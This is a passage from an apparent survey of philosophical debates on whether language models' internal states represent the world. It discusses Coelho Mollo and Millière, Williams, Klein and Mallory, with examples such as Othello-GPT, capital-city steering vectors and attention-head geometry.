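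Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure could determine whether a model means anything, when models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness and meaning are separate questions, since many simple organisms have states with content. The worry about the trainer and the bats is more serious. Judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate, so the argument depends on how well their beliefs match the facts. If the judges share a mistake, the training favours states that fit the mistake.

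Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can sometimes be enough. There are many more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation described. Their best example is Othello-GPT, whose representation of the board developed because it helped predict legal moves. They expect this only in limited domains, since few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's. On their account, representation depends on a model's history, so an untrained model that happened to have the same weights as a trained one would represent nothing, though even a little further training would begin to give it functions.

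Williams asks whether structural correspondences could connect a language model to the world. Many such correspondences exist. In one study, the similarities between the patterns that language models produced for colour words modestly matched the similarities between the colours themselves. But the way people use colour words may have the same structure, and the models might be using the correspondence with word use instead.

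To choose between the two, we need to know what counts as success for the model. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses a model's training history to decide which task it has. A model with only the basic training has the task of predicting probable text, while one also trained on people's preferences can have the task of giving true answers.

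Knowing that a model's task is to predict text does not settle what it uses to do so, because it could draw on a representation of the real capitals. To find out, Williams proposes adjusting the model's activation space to fit the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, then adjusting it to fit the statistics of word use, and seeing which change improves performance more. The relations and the statistics differ because, for instance, people may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra.

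Existing experiments provide some of the evidence needed to choose between the descriptions. In one, researchers found a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding it to the patterns for other countries tended to produce their capitals, although it had no effect in 37% of cases. In another, researchers pushed the activations for a city away from its true latitude and longitude, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that the models in the second experiment had only the basic training, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were rather than whether they were true. The researchers also did not compare the effect with that of disturbing the statistics of word use. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world through structural correspondences, but that nobody has yet collected the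 evidence needed to tell whether they do. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, defends the rival view that they are models of the text they learned from, mainly on the basis of how their architecture processes language.

Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, argues that one model may contain several kinds of representation. The number that stands for a word at the input may be arbitrary, like a name. Other states can have an analogue format, in which similar states stand for similar things. A relation between two states can represent a relation between two things only if some operation in the model uses the relation between the states. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words, use such relations because they compare pairs of vectors by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. Mallory's conclusion assumes that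 networks can come to represent their training data, or more general features of it. If the conclusion is right, distances may be part of the content in an attention head even though they represent nothing in version A.

In a later blog post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a language model's contents do not match any human concepts. Training might favour states that track a feature of the world that is useful for prediction but that we have no word for. We could list "bird", "robin or canary" and "say 'bird'" for version A because we designed its inputs and outputs. The right description of a state in a language model may be missing from any list we would think to test.
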